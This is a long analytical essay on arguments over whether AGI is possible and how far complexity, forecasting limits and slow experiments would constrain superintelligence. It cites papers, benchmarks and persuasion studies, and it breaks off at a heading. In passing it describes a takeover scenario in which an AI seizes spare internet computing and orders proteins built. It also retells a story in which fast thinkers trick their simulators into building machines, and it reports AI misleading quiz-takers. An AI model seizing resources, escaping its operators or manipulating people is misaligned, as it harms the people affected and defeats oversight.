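Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith conclude that AGI is impossible. They made the case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) and defended it in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, acting among other complex systems such as organisms and societies.
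2. No mathematical model can capture a complex system well enough for engineers to reproduce its behaviour.
3. A computer can run only mathematical models.
4. No computer can therefore have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith think the limit lies in mathematics, which can describe regular patterns but not irregular ones. Faster hardware would make no difference to this argument. The argument doesn't rely on a soul either, because they are materialists.

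They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system until it goes out of control. A complex system has some or all of seven features:

- Its parts and boundaries change over time.
- Different kinds of part interact in different ways.
- Several physical forces act on it at once.
- It is non-ergodic.
- A supply of energy keeps it from settling down.
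- Its behaviour depends on its surroundings.
- It is chaotic.

In a reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith (2024) wrote that any one of these features makes a system complex and that human intelligence has all seven. This makes the second premise a very strong claim. Landgrebe and Smith accept that astronomers can approximate the solar system well, even though it is chaotic over millions of years, so having one of the seven features evidently does not rule out a useful model.

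### What "non-ergodic" means

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling one die 6,000 times gives about the same average as rolling 6,000 dice once. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly stakes everything on a coin toss. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their starting wealth, a loss of about 5% a round. The table shows the wealth of players who start with $100.

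| Rounds | Average wealth | Wealth of the middle player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

A few very lucky players account for the high average, while almost everyone else is ruined.

This matters for machine learning because developers judge a model by its average error on examples. That average reliably predicts later error only if later cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of situations. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the mix always changes and good results in training don't guarantee good results in new situations.

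The coin game is non-ergodic but easy to model. A short program can calculate the chance of every result and find a better strategy. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies that wealth by 1.125 after a win and by 0.9 after a loss, a typical gain of about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not apply to real complex systems. They may be right, but then non-ergodicity alone is not the obstacle. Their argument also depends on the claim that the world's patterns change faster than a machine can adapt.

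An AI system can still succeed in a new situation without a guarantee that it will. In early 2020 no doctor had trained on COVID-19, but doctors knew a lot about other respiratory viruses, and much of it applied. An AI system can similarly use what it learned from related cases, and it can also read about new events or be retrained on recent data.

### Universal approximation and brain simulation

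Defenders of AGI sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem. It states that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired, if it has enough units. They argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to actions, some network must be able to approximate it.

Landgrebe and Smith give three objections to using the universal approximation theorem to argue for AGI. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists but not that training will find it. It covers a bounded range of inputs, whereas life keeps producing new inputs. It also assumes that there is one fixed function to match. All three objections are correct, and the theorem is not good evidence that AGI is achievable, but this does not show that AGI is impossible.

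Another argument starts from Deutsch's principle that a universal computer could simulate any physical process, and therefore a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this principle is unproven, and that using it would require the exact state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. That requirement is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a brain this way. Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. But a real brain can't do that either, so a simulation that did no better would still be as intelligent as a person.

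### Doubts about benchmark scores

Landgrebe and Smith also reject the evidence from AI tests. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some models could also reproduce official solutions from memory, which suggests the answers had been in their training data. On a newer test that used unpublished code, leading models at first scored about 23%, though its tasks were also longer and harder.

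They cite similar problems elsewhere. Some models could guess wrong options that had been hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model on a popular ranking site and published only the best result. These are cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

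These criticisms are fair. Memorised answers make scores too high, but some of the flawed programming tests made scores too low by rejecting correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests do not prove their thesis, and that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent memorisation.

### Whether acting well requires a full model

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that a machine need not reproduce the brain to do what the brain does. A self-driving car must have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't need a mathematical proof of safety. Rapaport also finds a gap in the second premise. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no known mathematics captures complex systems, and then conclude that none ever could. They offer no proof comparable to Turing's, which showed that no possible program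 can solve the halting problem. They rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that no new mathematics will capture these systems.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never demanded perfection. They say nobody knows how to emulate, at any level of exactness, even a parrot mastering a new situation while foraging. This makes their claim more reasonable, but it also replaces a claim of mathematical impossibility with a question about how far approximate models can go, which only experiments can settle.

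The philosopher Jonathan Simon raises a dilemma about how people cope with complex surroundings. If coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of the weather or the stock market, people don't cope, because hurricanes and crashes still surprise them. If coping means something less, a machine with rough models might cope too. Simon (2023) notes that computer models of hurricanes are among the best tools people have for coping with them. He set out the argument in full in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the reasoning he criticised was flawed but denied that it was theirs.

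Simon also distinguishes between copying one particular thing and making another of the same kind. No model can predict exactly where a given hurricane will be in three weeks, but a model can produce realistic hurricanes. Similarly, an AGI needs general intelligence but doesn't have to match any particular person.

People get by with very partial models. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant's crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known was there. He had noticed only that the fire did not fit the pattern of kitchen fires he had seen, and he had no model of the building.

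Evolution supplies even simpler shortcuts. An animal can spit out a bitter berry without knowing anything about toxins. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes such reactions as stand-ins for natural selection because they reject a harmful choice before it can kill the animal. This one works because bitterness and poison often occur together, although it sometimes fails.

*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a machine that partly emulates a mind to a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather. The comparison weakens the paper's argument, because weather forecasts save many lives despite being partial.

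### What AI performance shows about the impossibility claim

Some of the claims behind this argument were specific enough to test. Landgrebe and Smith argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that AGI requires the ability to hold a human dialogue, and that no program can emulate such dialogue because it cannot be modelled mathematically. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. Participants judged GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a human character, to be the person 73% of the time. The chats were short, and sounding human differs from understanding, but a mathematical model produced the kind of behaviour that Landgrebe and Smith had ruled out.

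Landgrebe and Smith also wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT can respond only to prompts about its training material, whereas general intelligence requires responding to new situations. In a 2026 paper, they predicted that machines will keep failing on material absent from their training. Six weeks after the date of that paper, Alpöge and Claude announced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No training text contained the proof, and a computer has checked it, so neither memorisation nor a badly designed test can explain the result.

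They could reply that mathematics is a logic system with fixed rules, and that their thesis still holds for messier tasks, such as their own examples of looking after small children in a playground and answering a heckler with a joke. Epoch AI's trials on real tasks showed that AI systems remain weaker at messy work. But Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) links to an article in which the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues say that LLMs have already reached the human level.

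Language models are partial models of a complex system, as Landgrebe and Smith accept, and the range of things these models can do has kept growing. This record is strong evidence that AGI is not impossible in principle, though it does not prove that AGI is achievable.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

Modelling a society raises a difficulty that modelling a single brain does not, because the facts about a society are scattered among millions of people. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek used this to argue against central planning. A planner who knew every resource and everyone's preferences could find the best plan by logic, but no single mind has all these facts. One person knows of a half-empty ship, another of an idle machine or a worker whose skills are underused. Statistics can't convey this knowledge because they group together things that differ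 in location and quality.

Prices solve part of the problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes, although hardly any of them know about the mine. The price carries only a few digits of information, but this is the information the manufacturers need.

Some economic knowledge does not exist until people trade. A café owner can't look up how many customers would pay $12 for a new dish, because the customers don't know until they see the menu. For this reason, Hayek called competition a discovery procedure in a 1968 lecture. People also have little reason to tell a planner the truth. A factory manager who wants an easy target will understate what the factory can produce, whereas an owner who misjudges its capacity loses money.

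More computing power helps with the calculation, which Hayek did not regard as the main difficulty. AI may also help gather the facts. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that sensors, sales records and transcripts let AI record knowledge that once stayed in workers' heads, and that AI can then process far more of it than any head office could. Walmart may now know more about a town's tastes from its central data than a local shopkeeper does.

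Their model compares a firm in which headquarters owns the assets with one in which local managers do. When only the manager can hold the local knowledge, the firm produces more if the manager also owns the assets, because the manager then has more reason to invest effort. When AI makes the knowledge transferable, central ownership is sure to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which a manager's extra effort yields more when headquarters directs all the assets together, and α is the share of that yield the manager could achieve without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central control is better whenever coordination raises the yield by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms and less independence for local managers, though they also discuss conditions that favour decentralisation.

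AI can't gather preferences that people haven't yet formed, although it might narrow down which new dishes are worth trying. The planner's task also grows if everyone else has AI, because firms and households will invent products and change their plans faster. Hayek's argument is therefore still a reason to doubt that one mind could plan everything, but it isn't a reason to favour human minds over artificial ones. Many AI systems could each act on local knowledge and trade with one another, as Genewein and colleagues suggest.

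### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People also react to predictions about themselves. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, points out that a market forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts.

Accurate forecasts are sometimes still possible. Suppose an app forecasts that n cars will use a bridge in the next hour, and drivers respond so that 900 − n/2 cars turn up. A forecast of 800 would bring only 500 cars, but a forecast of 600 would be correct. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that, under fairly general conditions, there is a forecast that remains correct after people respond to it. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will respond, which is usually the hard part.

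### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more modest claim than Landgrebe and Smith. They accept that machines can model society to some extent, but claim that trained people are already close to the best possible performance at forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at these tasks, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. Their claim depends on the size of the irreducible error, the part that comes from chance.

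Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If an event has a true probability p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and only the second depends on the forecaster's skill. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.21, while someone who says 50% can expect 0.25, so even a superintelligence could improve on the 50% forecast by only 0.04.

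The probability p depends on what the forecaster can know. A card drawn from a shuffled pack has a 50% chance of being red, but the chance is 0 or 100% for someone who has seen it. An error that is irreducible with one set of data may therefore be avoidable with another.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known evidence of low predictability comes from a contest that the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020. A long-running study had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child around 2000 and had recorded 12,942 variables by the time the child was nine. The organisers asked teams of researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The teams saw the outcomes for half the families and made predictions for the rest.

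The organisers scored the 160 teams by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

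When 160 teams with different methods all do badly, the fault probably doesn't lie in any one method, but chance is only one of the other explanations. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, so even a strong pattern could be hard to find. The surveys also missed important events and relationships, which Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues found by interviewing 40 of the families in a 2024 follow-up study. The contest shows that these surveys were a poor basis for predicting individual lives, but not how predictable those lives were. The poor results are a good reason not to use such predictions to make decisions about a particular child.

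### AI compared with expert forecasters

ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks language models and people about events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't be in any training data. Its human experts are superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute adjusts the Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions. In October 2025 it reported these results:

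| Forecaster | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.081 |
| GPT-4.5 (released in 2025) | 0.101 |
| GPT-4 (released in 2023) | 0.131 |

The best models were already ahead of the general public, and their scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

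Tournaments in 2025 had similar results. In the spring, a team of professional forecasters clearly beat the best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. That summer, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a 60-question contest.

These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since no system had beaten the best people. But the models tested are more than a year old, and improvement showed no sign of slowing as scores approached the expert level. If human experts are close to the limit of what can be predicted, progress should level off near their score. Improvement well past that point would mean that part of what looked like chance was human error.

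Earlier research gives some reason to expect that forecasting can improve. Sotala cites a finding that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. Anyone who had studied only the other participants would have overestimated the role of chance. Sotala also reports that people can mentally simulate only about three causes at a time, and that forecasters improved when they worked in teams and shared information. An AI can keep track of more causes and read much more than a person can.

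People also learn little from experience without quick and clear feedback. Sotala cites a review in which weather forecasters, who get such feedback daily, performed well, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts performed badly. An AI could practise on thousands of past questions if its developers kept the answers out of its training data.

### Controlled studies of AI persuasion

In a study published in 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive.

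Another 2025 experiment, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, tests something closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. Some of its more than 1,200 participants answered quiz questions for a bonus while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding.

| Persuader | Right answers when steered correctly | Right answers when misled |
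|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Human | 78% | 62% |
| AI | 82% | 55% |

People who followed misleading advice lost money, so the AI was better than the human persuaders at getting people to act against their own interests. The stakes were small, though, and the human persuaders were not professionals.

In an experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues with 4,955 Americans, GPT-4's messages on divisive political issues were about as persuasive as messages by human experts. A larger study by Hackenburg and others, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive versions tended to make more false claims.

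AI was therefore more persuasive than ordinary people by 2025, and an older model had matched experts. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could talk someone into giving up their savings or betraying their employer. People can end the conversation, ask a friend or distrust the source, and this may limit any persuader more than a lack of skill.

### How to tell chance from missing data and weak methods

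An unexplained error might be due to chance, missing information, too few examples or a poor method. Researchers can check for each.

- If a new method does better on the same data, the old method was at fault.
- If accuracy keeps rising as they add more cases, they had too few examples.
- If new measurements improve the predictions, the earlier data were incomplete.
- If the same starting conditions lead to different results, the difference comes from chance or from something that nobody measured.

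The last and most direct check would be to rerun history. Nobody can do that, but in 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran a small-scale version. They built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these visitors into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts.

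The same songs ranked differently in different worlds. One that ranked 26th when listeners chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another. Early downloads attracted more downloads, so small chance differences grew. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but no study of the songs alone could have predicted the winner. A forecaster who saw the first few hundred downloads would do better, much as a weather forecaster does better with recent measurements.

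These checks can show that an error is reducible, but they can't easily show that it is irreducible. Even when no known method or measurement reduces the error further, a better one may exist, as the success of AI weather models showed.

### Why a small edge can be worth a lot

Even when outcomes depend mostly on chance, a slightly better forecaster can gain a lot over many decisions. Suppose a lender makes a million loans a year and 5% of the borrowers default. A better model that cuts the rate to 4.9% prevents 1,000 defaults. If each default costs the lender $6,000, the model saves $6 million a year, although it still can't predict which borrowers will lose their jobs.

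Skill matters more when decisions are repeated, as in a contest of many rounds, because the gain from skill grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. This assumes that the decisions are independent. Loans may not be, because a recession can make thousands of borrowers default together, which leaves the lender with something closer to one large bet.

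The edge also shrinks if competitors have it. If every lender uses the same model, borrowers may get cheaper loans while no lender earns more. A government deciding whether to go to war can't make the same bet many times, so a forecast that is right 52% of the time instead of 50% is of little use to it.

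## Experiments, materials and time as limits on fast thinkers

Better forecasts and decisions have no effect until someone acts on them, and acting takes time. Factories take years to build, cells take time to divide, and many scientific questions can't be answered without experiments. If these delays account for most of the time that progress takes, much faster thinking may speed it up only slightly.

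### Kelly's criticism of "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly made this argument in "Thinkism", a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. The title is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, learns to design proteins within hours and orders some from laboratories by email. The proteins arrive two days later and, once mixed, assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced machines.

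Kelly thinks people will probably build a machine cleverer than themselves, but he expects little to happen the next day. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading every published paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Getting the data requires experiments on living things, and these take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells.

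In a later post, *The Thinkism Fallacy* on The Technium, Kelly added that science also needs imagination and perseverance, and that the cleverest people often lose to the most persistent. This argument is weaker against machines, because they can repeat an experiment as often as their owners allow. Kelly (2017) also lists the idea that a superintelligence could "solve most of our problems" among five assumptions that he says have no evidence.

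Kelly is right that thinking does not supply missing data. But he also hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly, so he disputes only how fast progress would be. He tells readers that they needn't worry about a sudden transformation in their lifetimes, but this doesn't follow from his argument, because a lifetime is long enough for many rounds of experiments that each take months or years.

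### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), tried to estimate how much these delays matter. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from an idea in economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, a project that is short of something other than intelligence gains little from more intelligence. He lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

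- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells, animals and machinery take time to respond, and many experiments build on the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic or too complex to predict.
- People set limits through laws, habits and fears, which have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
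- Physical laws allow no exceptions.

Amodei expects intelligence to get around some of these obstacles in the long run. For example, a new laboratory method might replace slow experiments on animals, and better engineers might build a bigger collider sooner. He imagines millions of AI copies, each cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses they would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that they could achieve 100 years of progress in one year.

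This estimate of a tenfold gain depends on how biology advances. Amodei thinks about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries. He takes this as a sign of skill, but successful researchers also attract more money and better students.

His best example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that comes from the immune system of bacteria. He says biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see how they could use it. A Japanese team did notice the odd DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for. In 2005 researchers found, mainly by comparing sequences already in databases, that parts of them matched viral DNA. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the sequences protect bacteria from viruses, and another in 2012 showed how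 to use the system to cut chosen DNA. A better thinker might have made the connection sooner, but would still have needed the virus sequences and the experiments.

### A drug project with ten years of trials

The time a research project takes is roughly

T = W/s + n × E

where W is the thinking time at human speed, s is how many times faster the thinker is, n is the number of experiments that must follow one another, and E is the length of each. Take a drug project with two years of thinking and four trials of two and a half years each.

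| Change | Thinking | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 4 × 30 months | 12 years |
| Thinking is 1,000 times faster | 18 hours | 4 × 30 months | 10 years |
| Better choices also avoid two failed trials | 18 hours | 2 × 30 months | 5 years |
| A stronger drug also halves each trial | 18 hours | 2 × 15 months | 2.5 years |

Faster thinking alone saves about two years because, as Amdahl's law implies, the total time is still limited by the trials, which it doesn't speed up. Larger savings come from better thinking that removes or shortens trials.

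A stronger drug shortens a trial because fewer patients are enough to show that it works. Amodei points out that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. For a trial that compares two equal groups, statisticians use a rule of thumb:

patients per group = 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the drug's average effect divided by the usual spread between patients. A trial of a weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs only 100. If hospitals can recruit 40 patients a month across both groups, the stronger drug's trial finishes recruiting 15 months sooner.

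Even a perfectly chosen drug takes time to test. A side effect that appears after five years takes five years to observe, unless researchers find an earlier sign of it. Amodei considers such early signs especially important for research on ageing, because ageing otherwise takes decades to measure.

The COVID-19 vaccines show both effects. Moderna settled on its design within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, helped by decades of earlier research. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Testing took many times longer than design, even though the trials were quick by normal standards because the vaccine worked very well and the virus was spreading fast. Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

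### How much an ideal reasoner could learn from little data

Kelly assumes that science needs far more data than it now has. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people use only a tiny part of the information they already have.

In his short story, the average person has an IQ of 140. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and spell out a message of about 4 million bits over seven weeks. Scientists study it for years and end up with two leading theories. One holds that the message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other that it is a grid of cells that change by a simple rule. Ten years later a second message begins, and its first 128 bits fit only the first theory.

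The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings running the people's universe on a computer. To them, the people inside are like a fast-thinking AI. The people work out the senders' physics and psychology, then build their own machines in the senders' world by tricking someone into mixing some chemicals. This takes three of the senders' days, which is half a billion years for the people.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

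The theoretical part of this argument is sound. One bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore single out one of about a million equally likely theories, and a webcam frame can contain 7 million bits. Scientists extract far less information from their data, as researchers showed when they found viral DNA in old databases.

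But data help to choose between two theories only if the theories predict different data. Bayes' rule for comparing theories A and B is

new odds = old odds × P(data | A) ÷ P(data | B)

If both theories predict the camera's recording equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however long the reasoner thinks.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 reply by a computational physicist, gives several theories that fit the same webcam frames. Masses might attract each other, the ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. The attraction between two apples would do little to decide between these theories, because it is too weak for any webcam to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and even a slight draught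 would move them further.

Watching an apple fall doesn't provide all the evidence needed to understand gravity. In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory using lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance, enclosed in a case to keep out air currents. Part of the evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory came from Mercury's orbit, which shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

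One commenter replied that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when written as an equation, so an ideal reasoner would keep both in mind. Einstein started from the fact that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. So Yudkowsky's claim that a reasoner would think of the theory is plausible. But thinking of a theory is much less useful than knowing it is true. In Yudkowsky's story, a planet of brilliant scientists took years to narrow the possibilities to two theories, then used new data to choose between them.

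A better reasoner can still find the right theory with far fewer experiments. Suppose a thousand theories are equally likely and each experiment gives a yes or a no. Testing the theories one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. A researcher who can always find an experiment that splits the remaining theories in half needs about ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If each experiment takes a month, that cuts the project from about 42 years to ten months. No intelligence could reliably find the right theory with fewer than ten of these yes-or-no experiments. An instrument that returns thousands of measurements at once could lower the number further, which may be why new tools have mattered so much in biology.

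### The embodied bottleneck

Genewein and colleagues think a superintelligence may have to form new concepts from raw data instead of relying on human ones. These concepts would have to match physical reality to be useful, and only observation and experiment can show whether they do. The researchers call this requirement the embodied bottleneck. An AI might propose a new biological mechanism in seconds, but confirming it would take as long as the experiment. Chemical reactions have fixed rates, heavy objects take time to move, and nobody can simulate a new organism precisely.

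If this bottleneck is serious, machine intelligence may improve only as fast as experimental science does. The bottleneck would also slow down an AI that tries to design better chips for itself. A silicon wafer typically takes about three months to pass through an advanced chip factory, so an AI that thought of a better manufacturing process in a minute might have to wait that long to see whether it worked.

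The bottleneck affects some fields much more than others. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and electronic engineers can test many designs in simulation because they know the equations that govern circuits. Biologists have no such equations for a whole cell. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) says major AI gains came more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because of the need for laboratory work.

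*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) argues that science is still far from the limit on how fast experiments can be done. Companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that experiments are too slow. It would be a strange coincidence if science had run short of talent just as its experiments became as fast as possible. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, for example, a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from a much smaller and quicker test.

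He is probably right that experiments could be run faster than they are now. But companies' complaints are poor evidence that experiments cause little delay. A sensible company spends money on both researchers and equipment until neither is clearly the better buy, so both can slow its progress at once. If researchers became almost free, slow experiments would soon be the main complaint.

### Choosing better experiments

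*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. Each model was given eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate AI always wrote the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

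The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. A model's attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

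TasteVal also offers some evidence that thinking can replace experiments. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as efficient, though the margin of error included no improvement. A researcher who can confidently predict a result also does not need to run the experiment. When asked to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the smallest possible error.

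Other results were less impressive. The quality of the models' final solutions doubled only about every 15 months. None of the 540 solutions the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature, although none of the human solutions did either. Models were also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky result, because they rarely repeated an experiment. When the researchers hid the scoring rule for four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by about half, but four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

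A multiplier of 2.3 would cut the ten years of drug trials to a little over four. TasteVal is not evidence that trials would speed up by exactly that much, because scoring one of its solutions usually took less than ten minutes. An AI researcher can test and reject some ideas within an hour, whereas a medical researcher may get only a few attempts in a career.

### Designing proteins

A test from biology is closer to the drug example. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. Drug developers want proteins that bind (attach) to a chosen target, for example to block a signal that helps a cancer evade the immune system.

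Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports laboratory tests of proteins designed with GPT-6.2. The model received the structures of five target proteins, with the attachment points marked, and wrote code that generated shapes to fit them. A specialised model proposed amino acid sequences, and other models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. Eighteen of the 35 bound the same target, while another target had only one success.

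At that average rate, a laboratory needs about nine tests for each success. Earlier methods needed many more. In 2022 Longxing Cao and colleagues at the University of Washington tested tens of thousands of designs for each target, and typically fewer than 1% bound. But much of the improvement came before GPT-6. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a higher success rate than 10.9%, though such rates depend on how strictly researchers select designs and how they define binding.

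UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* notes that some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce their training data. For the same new shape, however, the model proposed two sequences that differed in 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding, which is evidence against simple copying.

Better design has therefore removed a huge number of tests at the start of drug development, but the slower tests remain. A protein that binds its target may still be toxic, break down too quickly or fail to help patients, and finding out requires trials on animals and people.

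### Untested ideas and harder research

If AI speeds up only the early stages of research, work will pile up at the slower later ones, such as testing and checking. Suppose a laboratory has 12 ideas a year and can test ten, so its backlog grows by two a year. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still tests ten a year and its backlog grows by 14.

The extra ideas help only if the AI also picks out the promising ones. If one idea in five is correct, testing ten at random gives two successes on average. An AI that doubles the share of correct ideas among those it tests would average four.

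Research may also need more effort over time because scientists make the easier discoveries first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the rate of progress in a field with the number of researchers working on it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

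The semiconductor industry took over 40 years to increase its number of researchers 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues argue that a company could achieve the same increase in artificial researchers within hours or weeks. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, after about 15 months the company could run 18 times as many for what the original number cost.

This reply is strong if progress depends mainly on thinking. But Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of chip researchers by dividing companies' research spending by a typical skilled wage, so the 18-fold rise includes spending on laboratories and equipment. Copying software does not multiply those. Genewein and colleagues accept that their argument covers only the thinking part of research. Faster research would also use up the easier ideas sooner.

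### Whether many excellent workers are enough

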